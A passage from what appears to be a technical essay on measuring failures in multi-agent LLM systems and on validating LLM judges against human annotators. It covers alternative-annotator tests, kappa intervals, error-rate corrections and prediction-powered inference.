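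### One decisive error or several

A single answer is easier to use because it gives the developer a place to start and can be marked right or wrong when a judge provides it. Choosing the earliest error also makes sense when later ones follow from it. In the train example, the search agent and the email agent did as they were told, so marking their steps too would add noise. The agreement that Luan and colleagues found also suggests that the question isn't entirely subjective.

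But the earliest error isn't always the best one to fix. A better planner would get this date right, while a better checker would also catch wrong cities, wrong times and errors nobody anticipated. If a dataset records only the planner's error, a judge that names the checker gets no credit for a useful answer, and a developer who counts errors per agent won't learn from those counts that the checker isn't working.

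Evidence from successful runs also counts against blaming a failure on the first mistake. Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, studied groups of models that debate a question over several rounds. They found at least one error in 91.2% of 500 debates that ended with the correct answer. Reasoning errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, at 35%. The models failed to recover from an error in 37% of the successful debates and 94% of the failed ones.

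The second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because a debate that ends with a wrong answer has by definition failed to recover from something. The failed debates were also labelled with a prompt that assumed a failure, and the successful ones with a prompt that hid the outcome. The equal rate of reasoning errors is harder to explain away, and it means that an early mistake in a failed run didn't necessarily cause the failure.

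One could test a supposedly decisive error by correcting it and rerunning the rest of the task, but models don't behave the same way each time. When Luan and colleagues restarted failed tasks without changing anything, the same failure returned in only 68% of runs. They then built a tool that replays the recorded run up to a chosen step and lets the agents continue from there, which raised the figure to 81%. Restarting the whole task, with or without feedback on the failed answer, repaired at most 6.9% of failures in three attempts, so most runs that didn't repeat the old failure must have failed in a new way.

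Replaying a run up to a suspicious step and giving the agent specific guidance there repaired 20.2% of failures in one attempt. This is strong evidence that localised repairs can work better than starting again. About 80% of failures remained. In those runs, the tool may have picked the wrong step or given poor guidance, or the agents may have made another mistake later, in which case no single correction would have been enough.

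Judges seem to do better when the benchmark accepts several answers. In and colleagues had each judge read a run three times. They ranked the steps by how often the judge named them and compared this ranking with the experts' on a scale from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on the hand-built system and 0.79 on the shorter, automatically generated runs, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31.

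They attribute the poor results on Who&When to its assumption of a single answer rather than to the models. That goes too far, because the models, the annotations and the scoring all changed at once, and 0.44 still leaves a lot of room for improvement. Combining one reading from each of three models did somewhat better than combining three readings from one model, with a best score of 0.50 on the hand-built system.

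For debugging, an annotator could record every error that contributed to the failure and mark the earliest one whose correction would probably have saved the run. The train example would then have two errors and one suggested starting point. This adds little work once someone has read the trace.

### How many traces a taxonomy needs

A scheme built from too few traces will leave out rare failures. If a type of failure occurs in a share *p* of traces, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* randomly chosen traces is:

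1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Share of traces with the failure | 15 traces | 50 traces | 150 traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 96% | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |
| 5% | 54% | 92% | Nearly 100% |
| 2% | 26% | 64% | 95% |
| 1% | 14% | 39% | 78% |

Fifty traces are therefore plenty for broad categories but too few for many narrow ones. One example is rarely enough to write a good definition, so even more traces are needed.

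Pitre and colleagues report this kind of saturation in their scheme, which they built from 3,211 failed debates. The broad categories settled relatively quickly as they added traces, but they expect that new domains could still reveal new narrow types. The stability of the broad categories is weak evidence of saturation, because the researchers chose all six in advance and then had language models work out the finer labels. The two most common categories, failures of recovery and of group decision-making, appear in 95% and 83% of the failed debates. Even communication problems, at about 18%, would almost certainly appear in the first 20 traces. Many of the narrower labels are much rarer, and in the researchers' own check, 29% of labels covered less than 5% of the traces.

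Adding traces from one kind of task doesn't help find failures that occur in another. Errors in calculating or representing numbers occur in 26% of failed debates about financial questions but 3% of other failed debates, and a thousand debates about ethics might contain none. MAST's use of seven different systems may therefore matter as much as its 150 or 200 traces.

Another way to check coverage is to ask people what went wrong before they see the categories. Three annotators per run answered this question for 200 of the failed debates. The researchers could match 98.1% of the errors the annotators described to a broad category and 93.4% to a narrow one. They could have been generous in their matching, but this is a better test than asking annotators to choose from a list, which makes almost any list look complete.

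The annotators then labelled the same runs using the scheme. Pitre and colleagues measured agreement as the number of labels two people shared, divided by the number that either used. It was 0.82 for broad categories and 0.73 for narrow ones. This measure doesn't correct for chance, which matters when two labels fit nearly every run. At the rates above, someone who gave every failed debate the two most common broad labels without reading it would get 89% of those labels right.

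## Deciding whether a judge may stand in for annotators

Benchmark developers often use a single kappa to decide whether a judge may stand in for annotators. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of tool use in multi-turn conversations, reports a kappa of 0.68 between people and its judge on whether a task succeeded, calls the agreement substantial and treats the judge as validated. But that figure alone doesn't show whether another person would have agreed with those people more closely than the judge did.

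### Comparing the judge with each annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) compares the judge with each human annotator in turn. At least three people independently label the same 50 to 100 items, and the judge labels them too. The test then has five steps.

1. Leave out one annotator, A.
2. On each item, score A's label by the share of the remaining annotators who gave the same label. Score the judge's label in the same way.
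3. Calculate how often A scored at least as high as the judge, and how often the judge scored at least as high as A. Ties count for both.
4. Test whether A's advantage over the judge is smaller than an allowance, ε.
5. Repeat this for every annotator, and correct for having run several tests. The winning rate is the share of annotators against whom the judge passes. If it is at least 0.5, the judge may replace an annotator.

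Step 4 uses a paired t-test:

t = (d − ε) / (s / √n)

Here d is A's share from step 3 minus the judge's share, s is the standard deviation of that difference across items, and n is the number of items. The judge passes against A if t is far enough below zero.

The allowance lets a researcher accept slightly worse labels from a judge because they are cheaper than a person's. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 when they are trained workers and 0.1 when they are crowd workers.

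Suppose three experts and a judge each mark 100 calls as right or wrong, and we compare the judge with one expert, A, by how well each matches the other two. If those two experts disagree on a call, the judge and A tie, because either label matches one of them. The judge and A score differently only when the other two experts agree and just one of the pair matches them, and that one scores higher.

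| Left out | Annotator better | Judge better | d | p-value, ε = 0.2 | p-value, ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 11 | 0.04 | 0.001 | 0.12 |
| B | 15 | 6 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.41 |
| C | 15 | 1 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.85 |

With an allowance of 0.2, the judge passes against A and B, even after the correction for three tests. Its winning rate is 2/3, so it may replace an annotator. With an allowance of 0.1, the same labels give a winning rate of 0. Calderon and colleagues found a similarly large effect when they tried a range of allowances on ten datasets. Almost every model passed when the allowance was above 0.3, and almost none passed when it was below 0.05.

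### What the test adds to a kappa threshold

A kappa threshold requires the same level of agreement for every task, whereas this test's requirement depends on how well people do. In one of the ten datasets, crowd workers chose which of 16 categories described the relationship between two words. Gemini 1.5 Pro matched their majority label 39% of the time but passed, because the workers agreed with one another only 33% of the time.

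A judge can also fail the test because there are too few items, so failure doesn't show that it is worse than people. In another dataset, experts compared pairs of conversations and agreed with one another 66% of the time. GPT-4o matched their majority label 68% of the time and still failed. Each expert had labelled only about 80 items, and each item had about two labels, so the sample was probably too small to show that GPT-4o was good enough.

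Weak annotators make the test easier to pass, so Calderon and colleagues ask researchers to report how well the annotators agreed. Rare labels are a bigger problem for tool calls. If three annotators all find the same 3 spurious calls among 100 and the judge finds none, each annotator beats the judge on 3 items and ties on the other 97. That makes d 0.03, so the judge passes against all three even with an allowance of 0.1. Calderon and colleagues suggest weighting the items so that rare labels count for more.

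*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a newer version of the test, handles this case better. It takes three human labels for each item and replaces one, chosen at random, with the judge's. It then measures how far this lowers Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects agreement for chance. By default, disagreement may grow by at most 10%. If the human alpha is 0.70, disagreement is 0.30, so alpha may fall by 0.03, to 0.67. The judge passes if the drop stays within this limit in at least 95% of random resamples of the data. The judge that reports no spurious calls would fail, because when annotators agree perfectly, the test allows no extra disagreement.

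This version also works when different people label different items, which is common in crowdsourcing. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models as judges on 20 datasets, and 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed. On one image dataset with known correct labels, 8 of the 9 combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the human annotators passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

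Omar and colleagues advise against using the test when human agreement is below 0.2. The limit grows with human disagreement. In their simulations, a judge answering at random began to pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Neither version of the test can detect a mistake that the judge shares with the annotators.

### Items with several acceptable labels

Both tests assume that an annotator's label expresses what the annotator thinks. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) object in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* that annotators usually have to choose one label even when they think several are reasonable.

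Suppose that on a Thursday a user asks for a train "next Saturday", and the model searches for the Saturday two days away. Annotators must label the call "correct" or "parameter error". Of these annotators, 40% accept only "correct", and 60% would accept either label. The share who choose "parameter error" is:

share who accept only "error" + share who accept both × chance that they pick "error"

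Suppose every annotator accepts "correct", 60% also accept "parameter error", and each must pick one label. If the annotators who accept both always pick the stricter one, "parameter error" gets 60% of the picks and becomes the majority label. A judge that says "correct" then counts as wrong, even though every annotator accepts that label. If those who accept both pick at random, "parameter error" gets 30% and the majority label is "correct", although the annotators' opinions haven't changed.

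This can lead a researcher to choose the wrong judge. Guerdan and colleagues had five commercial models rate the toxicity of comments. The usual validation selected a model that performed 34% worse than the one they selected after allowing for several acceptable ratings. The dataset has only forced choices, so the size of the difference probably depends on assumptions about how raters choose when two ratings seem reasonable.

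Better instructions can avoid the problem by letting annotators mark every label they would accept or choose "maybe." These options are unnecessary in clear cases, such as deciding whether Friday and Saturday are the same day. They would help with ambiguous dates, harmless extra calls, and long runs, where experts often disagree about which steps contributed to a failure.

Without such information, the choice of reference can decide the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026), a review, describes a judge that agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items but with the majority of experts on only 51%. If the question is yes or no and the experts are split, any answer agrees with at least one of them, so the 83% figure counts the judge as correct on every such item. The 51% figure counts every minority view as an error, including those that the other experts might have accepted.

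### What a small sample can support

A kappa from a small sample is very uncertain. A simple approximation for its standard error is:

standard error ≈ √(Po × (1 − Po) / n) / (1 − Pe)

The 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard errors on each side of the estimate. In *RideWay* (2026), a benchmark of how efficiently agents use tools, two annotators labelled 23 pairs of runs and agreed on 78.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.66. By this formula, the interval for kappa runs from about 0.39 to 0.92, or from "fair" to "almost perfect" in the bands of Landis and Koch.

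The table shows how slowly the interval narrows for a judge that agrees with an annotator on 78% of items (kappa of 0.63).

| Items | Agreed | Approximate 95% interval for kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 39 | 0.44 to 0.82 |
| 100 | 78 | 0.49 to 0.77 |
| 200 | 156 | 0.53 to 0.73 |
| 400 | 312 | 0.56 to 0.70 |

A sample of 50 items can show that this judge does better than chance, but it would take about 2,000 to bring the lower end of the interval above the 0.60 threshold for kappa.

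The interval accounts only for random sampling error. In *From Sentiment Classification to Actionable and Responsible Feedback* (2026), a review of research on student evaluations, a language model and one person agreed on whether to include 48 of 53 studies, for a kappa of 0.78. The formula gives an interval of 0.60 to 0.96. But according to the paper, the studies were a convenience sample, so the interval may not hold for the rest of the literature, and no second person labelled them, so the 0.78 can't be compared with agreement between two people.

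The number of real errors in a sample matters more than the sample's total size for measuring how many errors a judge misses. If the judge catches about 80% of errors, measuring that share to within 10 percentage points takes about 61 real errors. A random sample would need about 300 calls if 20% contain an error, and about 2,000 if 3% do. A sample that deliberately includes more of the rare cases can be much smaller if the researcher reweights the results.

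### Setting the threshold before seeing the labels

Researchers who try enough prompts can usually find one that gets a judge past a threshold. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) ran four judges with four prompts. Kappa ranged from 0.21 to 0.72 across 17 configurations, and for a single judge it varied by 0.23 to 0.39 depending on the prompt. Similarly, Omar and colleagues found that the number of passes rose from 71 to 95 when each judge could use the best of up to five prompts. Some of the extra passes may be real improvements and others luck. Testing the chosen prompts against human labels that weren't used to choose them would separate the two.

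*A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) set a threshold before anyone had labelled the data. The paper revises a June 2026 preprint about teams of trip-planning agents. The preprint reported that agents hallucinated more when they could read all their teammates' messages. Rodrigues has withdrawn this claim because the judge may have counted an agent's correct report of a teammate's mistake as a hallucination.

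For the revision, Rodrigues had three other judges re-score the outputs of a later version of the experiment. By the original judge's scores, the error rate in those outputs had risen by 27 percentage points when agents read one another's messages. The new judges separated errors an agent asserted from errors it attributed to someone else. By their scores, the rate of asserted errors fell by 2 points, which could be due to chance.

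The plan for the re-scoring, dated 12 October 2026, also sets rules for a human check of 120 outputs, each with six facts to label. The annotator may not be the author or use a language model. If kappa between the annotator and the majority of the judges is at least 0.60, the paper may describe the judges as checked against a person. If kappa is lower, the paper must report the annotator's rates next to the judges'. A separate rule reopens the main conclusion if the annotator's and judges' rates differ by more than 15 percentage points on the outputs that matter most. This rule is useful because kappa doesn't show whether a judge reports too many errors or too few.

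The human labels are still pending, so the judges remain unchecked. The rule also applies to the kappa estimate rather than the lower end of its confidence interval, so a result of 0.61 would pass even though the true value could easily be below 0.60. An interval would have to treat each output as one unit, because six labels from the same output aren't independent.

### Finding the cause of a disagreement

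If a judge fails its check, the researcher needs to know whether to change the judge, the instructions or the reference labels. Tai and Li (2026) propose a procedure for finding this out in *When F1 Is Not Enough*. They developed it for political texts, but it would work for any scheme with written definitions.

Reviewers first compare the judge's labels with the reference labels to find the category where the judge does worst and any category it clearly uses too often or too rarely. They then find which categories the judge confuses with each other. For each frequent confusion, a reviewer reads five to ten cases and checks which label the written rules support.

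| What the written rules support | Cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| The reference label | Judge error | Improve the judge |
| The judge's label, or the reference labels treat similar cases differently | Faulty reference labels | Re-examine the reference labels |
| Neither clearly, but a clearer wording of the existing definition would settle it | Faulty instructions | Rewrite the rule |
| Neither, and settling it would take a new criterion | An undecided question | Record it and leave the rule alone |

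They rewrite a rule only if the same fault appears in most of the cases they read, and then test the new wording on texts they had not used to find the fault. In both applications, the targeted errors became less common on the new texts.

One of these applications shows that trained annotators may know much that isn't in their instructions. The original coders of a scheme for political credit-claiming reached an alpha of 0.78 after several rounds of training. Independent coders who had only the published instructions reached about 0.43. A judge that receives only those instructions is in the same position as the independent coders, so some of its disagreements with the original labels come from gaps in the instructions.

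The table also helps with tool calls. PluginEval's definition of a correct answer, for example, leaves open whether an unnecessary call is an error. Someone has to decide that, because changing the judge can't settle it.

The diagnosis depends on the reviewer, who sees both labels while deciding which one the rules support. It would be more convincing if two reviewers worked independently, without knowing which label came from the judge.

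### Correcting a measured rate

A judge with known error rates can still be useful, because a researcher can correct the total it reports. Let *r* be the true share of calls with an error. The judge's sensitivity is the share of real errors that it flags, and its specificity is the share of good calls that it passes. The judge flags some calls rightly and others wrongly, so the rate it measures is:

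measured = *r* × sensitivity + (1 − *r*) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for *r* gives:

*r* = (measured + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges and adds an interval that reflects uncertainty in both the measured rate and the human labels used to estimate the judge's accuracy.

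The denominator, known as Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that flags good and bad calls equally often. When J is small, the correction becomes unstable. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark of agents that work with images, uses a judge to check whether the simulated user behaved properly. The judge agreed with a human annotator on 77 of 100 runs, with a kappa of 0.142, and the annotator marked 10 runs as failures. These figures imply that the judge marked 21 runs as failures, including 4 of the annotator's 10. Its sensitivity is therefore 0.40, its specificity 73/90, or 0.81, and its J only 0.21.

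On the same runs, the correction necessarily turns the judge's 21% back into the annotator's 10%. But if the judge flagged 25% of a new set of runs, 4 points more, the corrected rate would rise by 19 points, to 29%.

### One audit for two models

PluginEval's audit calls for a different formula, because it measured how often each of the judge's labels was right. The third reviewer confirmed 88% of the "parameter error" labels and found that 5% of the "correct" labels were wrong. If those 5% were all parameter errors, the corrected rate is:

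"parameter error" share × 0.88 + "correct" share × 0.05

For GPT-5.4, this gives 0.1708 × 0.88 + 0.4920 × 0.05, or 17.5% of positive queries. For Claude Opus 4.6, it gives 0.1844 × 0.88 + 0.6760 × 0.05, or 19.6%. The gap between the models grows from 1.4 to 2.1 percentage points.

This calculation assumes that the judge errs equally often on both models, so that 88% and 5% apply to each. The audit pooled results from all the tested models, so it can't confirm this. If 10% of GPT-5.4's "correct" labels were wrong instead of 5%, its corrected rate would be 20.0%, and it would have more parameter errors than Claude.

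The assumption also fixes the order of the two models in advance. Claude has more "parameter error" labels than GPT-5.4 and also more "correct" ones, because it misses fewer calls. Applying the same two percentages to both models will therefore always give Claude the higher rate.

Erring equally often can also mean having the same sensitivity and specificity on both models, which leads to a different answer. The third reviewer's figures imply a sensitivity of about 83% and a specificity of about 97% on Claude's calls. Among the queries on which GPT-5.4 made all the required calls, the judge found a parameter error in 25.8%. With Claude's sensitivity and specificity, the corrected share is:

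(0.258 + 0.967 − 1) / (0.828 + 0.967 − 1) ≈ 0.28

That is 18.7% of all positive queries instead of 17.5%, and it narrows the gap with Claude to 0.9 points. Both calculations use the same audit and seem equally reasonable, so a difference of one or two points between these models means little.

Judges sometimes err more often on some models than on others. In *RideWay*, an annotator checked the verdicts of a panel of judges on 75 runs, 30 by the twelve stronger models and 45 by the twelve weaker ones. The annotator disagreed with 7 verdicts, all on runs by the weaker models. If the panel had been equally reliable on both groups, a split this uneven in favour of the stronger models would happen only about 2% of the time.

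Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested a shared correction on two models' answers to multiple-choice questions, for which the correct answers were known. When Mistral Large judged the biology answers, its J was 0.38 for Qwen 2.5 and only 0.09 for Gemma 3. In the harder of the two subjects tested, correcting both models with one set of error rates produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse.

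Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, with an interval for the difference. An interval far from zero is a clear reason not to share the correction, but one that includes zero doesn't prove that the judge treats the models alike, especially in a small sample.

### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoids this assumption. People label a random sample of one model's calls, and the judge labels the same sample along with a much larger number of other calls by that model. The estimate starts from the human labels and uses the judge to adjust for an unusual sample:

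estimate = human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate on the other calls − judge's rate in the sample)

Suppose people find errors in 40 of 200 calls, or 20%. The judge catches 30 of them and wrongly flags 4 good calls, so it flags 17% of the sample. It flags 18% of 2,500 other calls. The sample seems to contain slightly fewer errors than the other calls, so with λ set to 1 the estimate is 20% + (18% − 17%), or 21%.

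The human labels alone would give a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. Combining them with the judge's labels reduces the margin to about 3.9 points, which would take nearly 400 human labels without the judge. The margin shrinks because the judge agrees with the annotators often enough that the differences between their labels vary less from call to call than the human labels do.

A newer version of the method, PPI++, adapts to a poor judge by choosing the weight λ that makes the estimate as precise as possible. If the judge's labels are only weakly related to the human labels, λ is close to 0, and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels. In Fiedler's simulations, PPI++ stayed reliable as the judge got worse, while the shared correction became increasingly misleading.

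The human-labelled sample has to resemble the calls being measured. Lee, Zeng and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can be biased when the sample differs, for example if people label mostly easy requests. The Rogan–Gladen correction would still work in that case, as long as the judge's errors depend only on whether a call is right. A judge that tends to miss wrong values in long calls wouldn't meet this condition.

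For comparing models, a random human-labelled sample from each is therefore safer, but it requires more labelling. At 200 calls per model, PluginEval's five models would need 1,000 labelled calls, compared with 300 in the audit of its judge. If people label the same queries for every model, differences in query difficulty largely cancel out, and a smaller sample may be enough.
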